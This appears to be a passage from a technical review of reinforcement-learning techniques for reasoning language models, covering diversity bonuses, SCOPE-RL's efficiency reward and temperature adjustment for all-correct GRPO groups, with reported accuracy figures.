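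The bonus adds information about variety rather than correctness, and variety is useful when a system can attempt a problem several times. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the bonus alone raised average accuracy by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2 points. Combined with restarting from failed responses, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 52.0% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that restarting works better with more varied openings to choose from. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points. Since the bonus also applies to correct responses in mixed groups, these results do not show how much the all-correct groups contributed.

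The second stage of SCOPE-RL rewards efficient reasoning instead. A language model labels each step of a correct response as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls with the other kinds and with the number of steps. Wrong responses earn zero. Compared with the first stage alone, this shortened responses by 16% with one training dataset and 4% with the other, while average accuracy rose by 0.5 and 2.4 points. The resulting reward variance is only as reliable as the model's labels, and when every response in a group is correct, GRPO's normalisation magnifies small scoring errors.

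A higher sampling temperature can also turn an all-correct group into a mixed one. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each prompt according to its history and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Razin and colleagues had raised the temperature for every prompt, but more randomness rarely produces a correct solution to a hard problem, though it easily causes mistakes on an easy one. These mistakes are real errors that the verifier can detect, but the policy may seldom make them at its normal temperature.
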